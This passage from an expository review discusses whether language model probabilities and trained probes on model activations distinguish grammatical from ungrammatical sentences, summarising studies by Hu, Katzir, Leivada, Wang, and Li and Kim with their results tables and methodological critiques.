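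The second prediction is that the difference in people's ratings of the two sentences in a pair should track the difference in log-probability. If plausibility affects both ratings and probabilities, it should largely cancel out within a pair. The ratings are from earlier studies in which speakers rated sentences one at a time on a seven-point scale. The English sentences came from articles in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry* and the Chinese ones from a syntax textbook. Hu and colleagues first removed the quarter of pairs that differed most in spelling, since the sentences in some pairs had almost nothing in common. One pair matched a sentence about falling apples with *The submarine emerged an abrupt emergence*.

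The differences were correlated in both languages. In English, the correlation weakened for less closely matched pairs, as predicted, but the Chinese data showed no clear trend. Hu and colleagues suggest that the Chinese pairs may vary too little in how well they match, or that the program that compares their meanings may be less accurate in Chinese. This test gives better evidence about grammar than the first, because there is no reason to expect a model that ignored grammar to follow the ratings.

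The third prediction is that probability separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly once they are pooled. Hu and colleagues tested raw probability and four adjusted versions, which correct for sentence length, word frequency or both. None had an AUC above 0.75, though averaging the log-probability over the words helped somewhat. On minimal pairs, the same models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability about 80% of the time.

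The remaining 20% are hard to interpret, because a model that has learned a rule can still choose wrongly if the two sentences express different messages. The framework also assumes that a mistake lowers a sentence's probability by about the same amount whatever the message. The two-by-two test of familiar and unfamiliar word combinations can check this assumption.

### The case against probability

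The linguist Roni Katzir objects to the whole approach in *Why Large Language Models Are Poor Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2023), a reply to the cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi, who had argued that such models are serious theories of how people know language. Katzir says that speakers can tell an unlikely sentence from an incorrect one, whereas a language model has only likelihood to go on. The distinction is therefore "entirely foreign" to these models, and a model that got more examples right would still lack it.

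Katzir illustrated the point by asking ChatGPT whether *are* or *destroys* better continues *The little duck that met the horses with the blue spots yesterday*. It chose *are*, which is ungrammatical because the subject, *duck*, is singular, and explained that *destroys* would introduce a sudden violent action.

This example relies on prompting, which can understate what a model has learned. The two words also give the sentence different meanings, so the choice mixes grammar with plausibility. A matched question would offer *destroy* and *destroys*. But Katzir's objection still holds after both corrections. An English speaker can reject *are* without seeing a matched alternative, and knows that *destroys* is odd for a different reason. Minimal pairs work only because a linguist has already decided which sentence is wrong and held everything else constant.

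Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025) tested a similar worry in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*. They wrote 50 ordinary sentences, such as *John was craving a glass of cold water*, and four variants of each. Eight models, with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, assigned a probability to every sentence and variant. They expected the ungrammatical variants to be the most surprising.

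| Ending | What is wrong | Surprisal compared with *water cold* |
|---|---|---|
| *cold beer* | nothing | lower in all eight models |
| *water cold* | word order | – |
| *cold tears* | an odd thing to want | no significant difference in seven, higher in one |
| *cold laptops* | laptops are not drinkable | higher in all eight, by 2.3 to 4.7 bits |

The models therefore reacted to every kind of problem, and most strongly to nonsense. Leivada and colleagues conclude that no surprisal pattern is specific to ungrammaticality. They compare the usual method to judging from people's faces whether a dish is too salty. If every dish in the experiment is either correctly salted or too salty, looks of disgust will line up with the salt, but outside the experiment too much oregano can also cause disgust.

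Hu and colleagues' framework predicts the same overlap. *A glass of water cold* expresses a common message, but its probability is reduced by one mistake in word order. *A glass of cold laptops* has no mistake but expresses something that hardly anyone would say. The experiment shows that these models assign a lower probability to the unusual message than to the word-order mistake.

Leivada and colleagues are right that nobody can tell from the probability of one surprising sentence whether the problem is grammar or meaning. Hu and colleagues address a different question and make a narrower inference. If a model reliably prefers the grammatical sentence in pairs that differ only in grammaticality, that is evidence that it is sensitive to grammar. But a model could lower the probability of ungrammatical sentences without representing what kind of problem they have.

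Leivada and colleagues also mention earlier work in which models gave *The teacher bought the laptop* a higher probability than *The laptop bought the teacher*. Both sentences are grammatical, so a difference in probability between two orderings of the same words can reflect plausibility instead of syntax. Pereira's comparison of Chomsky's sentence with its reversal is therefore evidence about grammar only because English speakers have already judged the reversal ungrammatical.

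The experiment with *water cold* leaves out one useful string, *a glass of laptops cold*. With it, the researchers could have measured whether the wrong order lowers the probability by the same amount when the words make no sense together. They acknowledge other limits too. The only ungrammatical pattern was a noun before its adjective, which is normal in Spanish, and some of the models were trained on text in several languages. *Water cold* may be less surprising to a model trained on a lot of Spanish than to an English speaker.

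### Looking for grammaticality inside the network

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, address Katzir's objection by asking whether models record grammaticality separately from probability. They trained a probe to tell ordinary sentences from damaged ones. The ordinary sentences were 50,000 examples from the *Wall Street Journal* and from books in Project Gutenberg, a library of free texts. A program damaged each one in one of three ways:

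- Insertion added one to five random words, as in *She bursts into tears fringe and walks away*.
- Deletion removed one to five words, as in *They allowed to be credible*.
- Local shuffling rearranged five neighbouring words, which turned *Have you been reading Spencer?* into *you reading Spencer Have been?*

To check the labels, Wang and colleagues had another language model judge 5,000 sentences of each kind. It accepted about 94% of the originals and 6% of the damaged versions. The probe scored each sentence from one layer's activations at its last token, usually a punctuation mark. The researchers did this for six models with one to nine billion parameters, none of them trained to follow instructions.

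They compared the probe's scores with average log-probability per token on three collections of English sentences the probe had not seen. BLiMP consists of minimal pairs generated from templates, CoLA of individual sentences with acceptability labels, and SyntaxGym of sets of sentences that test particular constructions. The ranges in the table cover the 95% confidence intervals of all six models.

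| Test | String probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP, choosing within pairs | 75–80% | 80–88% |
| BLiMP, sentences pooled (AUC) | 0.58–0.62 | 0.71–0.79 |
| CoLA (AUC) | 0.62–0.70 | 0.74–0.82 |
| SyntaxGym (AUC) | 0.49–0.56 | 0.55–0.71 |

The probe clearly outperforms probability on pooled sentences, where probability performs poorly for the reasons Hu and colleagues set out. Its AUC is still well below 1, so no threshold on its scores would cleanly separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences either. Probability remains the better measure for some rules. On pairs that test whether a word such as *themselves* matches the noun it refers to, probability was correct 98–99% of the time in every model, compared with 90–98% for the probe. Probability was also more accurate in every model on pairs with omitted words.

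The probe judged subject-verb agreement correctly 88–97% of the time, compared with 79–88% for probability. None of the three kinds of damage is designed to produce agreement errors, so the probe seems to detect something more general than traces of the damage.

The result was the opposite for plausibility. Wang and colleagues used pairs such as *The actor won the award* and *The actor won the battle*, in which both sentences are grammatical but one is less likely, and string probability did much better than the probe. The probe's scores also correlated only modestly with string probability, with rank correlations between 0.09 and 0.47 depending on the model and the test. These results are consistent with a network that represents grammaticality and probability at least partly separately.

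A second probe could predict a sentence's average log-probability from the activations at the last token, accounting for 51–68% of its variation. Adding the log-probability as an input to the grammaticality probe did not consistently improve its performance.

### The same probe in other languages

The researchers next applied the English-trained probe to six other languages without further training. The table gives the AUC for the smallest and largest of the four models they tested this way, with string probability first and the probe second.

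| Language | Llama-3.2, 1 billion parameters | Gemma-2, 9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish | 0.62, 0.68 | 0.66, 0.83 |
| Dutch | 0.58, 0.59 | 0.63, 0.73 |
| Italian | 0.58, 0.59 | 0.56, 0.70 |
| Russian | 0.44, 0.59 | 0.47, 0.65 |
| Japanese | 0.57, 0.57 | 0.59, 0.70 |
| Chinese | 0.55, 0.57 | 0.58, 0.67 |

The probe's AUC was never lower than probability's, though the two tied in Japanese for the small model and the probe's was only slightly higher in several other cases. On the Dutch minimal pairs, probability was better than the probe at picking out the grammatical sentence in all four models, by 2 to 9 percentage points. On the Chinese pairs, the probe was better in all four.

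Transfer between languages makes it less likely that the probe responds only to particular English words. Some kinds of damage, such as a function word in an impossible place, could still look alike in several languages. Probes trained on other languages transferred less well, and for the small Llama model their AUCs lay between 0.49 and 0.60. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because English dominates the models' training text. The comparison isn't quite fair, because those probes learned from collections of test sentences, while the English probe learned from tens of thousands of damaged sentences.

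### A simpler probe and more checks

Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, examined 25 models with between 14 million and 14 billion parameters. Their probe requires almost no training. They averaged the activations for a set of grammatical sentences and for a set of ungrammatical ones, then took the difference between the two averages as a direction in activation space. The probe classifies a new sentence as grammatical if its activations point towards the grammatical side.

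The probe's direction was computed from 1,600 example sentences that linguists had used in journal articles and a textbook. The probe was then tested on the 67 sets of sentences in BLiMP, each covering one kind of contrast. It counted as successful on a set if it was significantly better than a probe computed from randomly labelled sentences, and by at least 5 percentage points. By this modest standard, it succeeded on 13.4% of the sets in the smallest model and 94.0% in the largest. In a later test on five of the strongest models, mean accuracy on English was 66.6%, where guessing would give 50%.

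Li and Kim also used the probe to choose between the two sentences of each pair, as researchers do with probabilities. The probe did between 13.4 points worse and 6.9 points better than string probability, and it generally did better in larger models. So for small models, probabilities reveal more about grammar than this probe does.

The probe also detects an error only once it appears. In *These dogs likes to jump*, nothing is wrong before *likes*. Li and Kim computed separate probes for the word just before the error, the error itself and the end of the sentence. The first did not distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, but the other two did. Probes computed from one grammatical rule often worked on others too, though less accurately.

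Several further tests check whether the direction represents something other than grammar:

- Probability. Li and Kim computed the direction from improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, so that a probe sensitive to probability would learn the wrong lesson. Mean accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model, and rose in some.
- Plausibility, truth and other properties. They tested grammar probes on sentences that differed in how possible an event was, in whether a statement was true, or in ratings such as how easy a sentence is to picture. These probes succeeded in 11.2% of cases, against 55.9% when they moved between sets of grammatical contrasts. Probes for the other properties succeeded on grammar in 11.5% of cases.
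- Removing the overlap. Subtracting the directions for plausibility, truth and the rest from the grammar probe made almost no difference. Subtracting the average direction of other grammar probes left it unable to tell the sentences apart.
- Nonsense. They computed probes from sensible sentences and tested them on sentences whose verbs had unsuitable subjects or objects. Accuracy fell by only 1.1 points on average.

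The nonsense test is the closest of these to the two-by-two test. A probe that relied on familiar word combinations should have lost much more accuracy when the combinations became strange. The drop was small, but the probe was only a little better than guessing to begin with, so it had little accuracy to lose.

In the two Llama models, probes computed from English worked on German, French, Russian, Hebrew and Chinese almost as often as probes computed from those languages. In a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the English probes worked far less often.

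### From a probe to a grammar

Li and Kim think their work settles whether neural language models can represent grammaticality at all. Their checks on probability and plausibility weaken Katzir's claim that these models don't distinguish grammatical sentences from probable ones, because a single direction in the models' activations tracks grammaticality much better than probability. But reaching a conclusion about syntactic classes requires several more steps.

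Of the three kinds of damage in Wang and colleagues' training data, local shuffling is the most useful for this purpose. Like the shuffled language S(L), it changes only word order, so a probe can detect it only by using information about order. A randomly inserted word, such as *fringe* in a sentence about tears, is out of place in meaning as well as in grammar, so a probe could find many of these sentences by detecting a word that does not fit with the rest. Wang and colleagues trained a single probe on all three kinds of damage, so its scores do not show what it would have learned from shuffling alone. Its weakness on plausibility suggests that it did not depend mainly on words that are out of place in meaning, but a probe trained only on shuffled sentences would test this directly.

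A probe might also respond to unexpected words instead of ungrammatical sentences. Neither study's probability checks fully rule this out, because they used the probability of the whole sentence, and averaging can hide one very surprising word. The plausibility tests are better evidence against it. *Cold laptops* is more surprising than *water cold*, so a probe that only detected surprise should do well on these tests, but neither study's probe did.

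Even a perfect probe would show only that the information is present in the network, not that the network uses it. Wang and colleagues trained their probe on tens of thousands of labelled sentences, and Li and Kim's needed labels too, whereas comparing probabilities needs no training. A probe may outperform probability because the network represents a distinction that does not affect its predictions. To test this, researchers would have to change the activations along the probe's direction and see whether the network then gave ungrammatical continuations a higher probability. Li and Kim removed directions from their probe but left the networks unchanged. Kryvosheieva and colleagues did intervene on networks in their work on agreement, but on units that respond to particular rules.

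A probe that scores whole sentences does not by itself show that a model sorts words into syntactic classes. It can detect the damage in *you reading Spencer Have been?* from the function words alone, as with *a woman reads chapter a*. Li and Kim say they have not yet connected their direction to representations of sentence structure, and they plan tests with nonce words.

Using strings with no function words would make the test stricter. A probe that tracks grammar should score *wounds eat theorems* above *wounds theorems eat* by nearly as much as it scores *cats fear rats* above *cats rats fear*. Researchers could then replace *eat* with an invented word and move its embedding from the region of known verbs to the region of known nouns. If the probe's score for the sentence fell as the embedding moved, that would be evidence that the network's representation of grammaticality depends on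 word classes.
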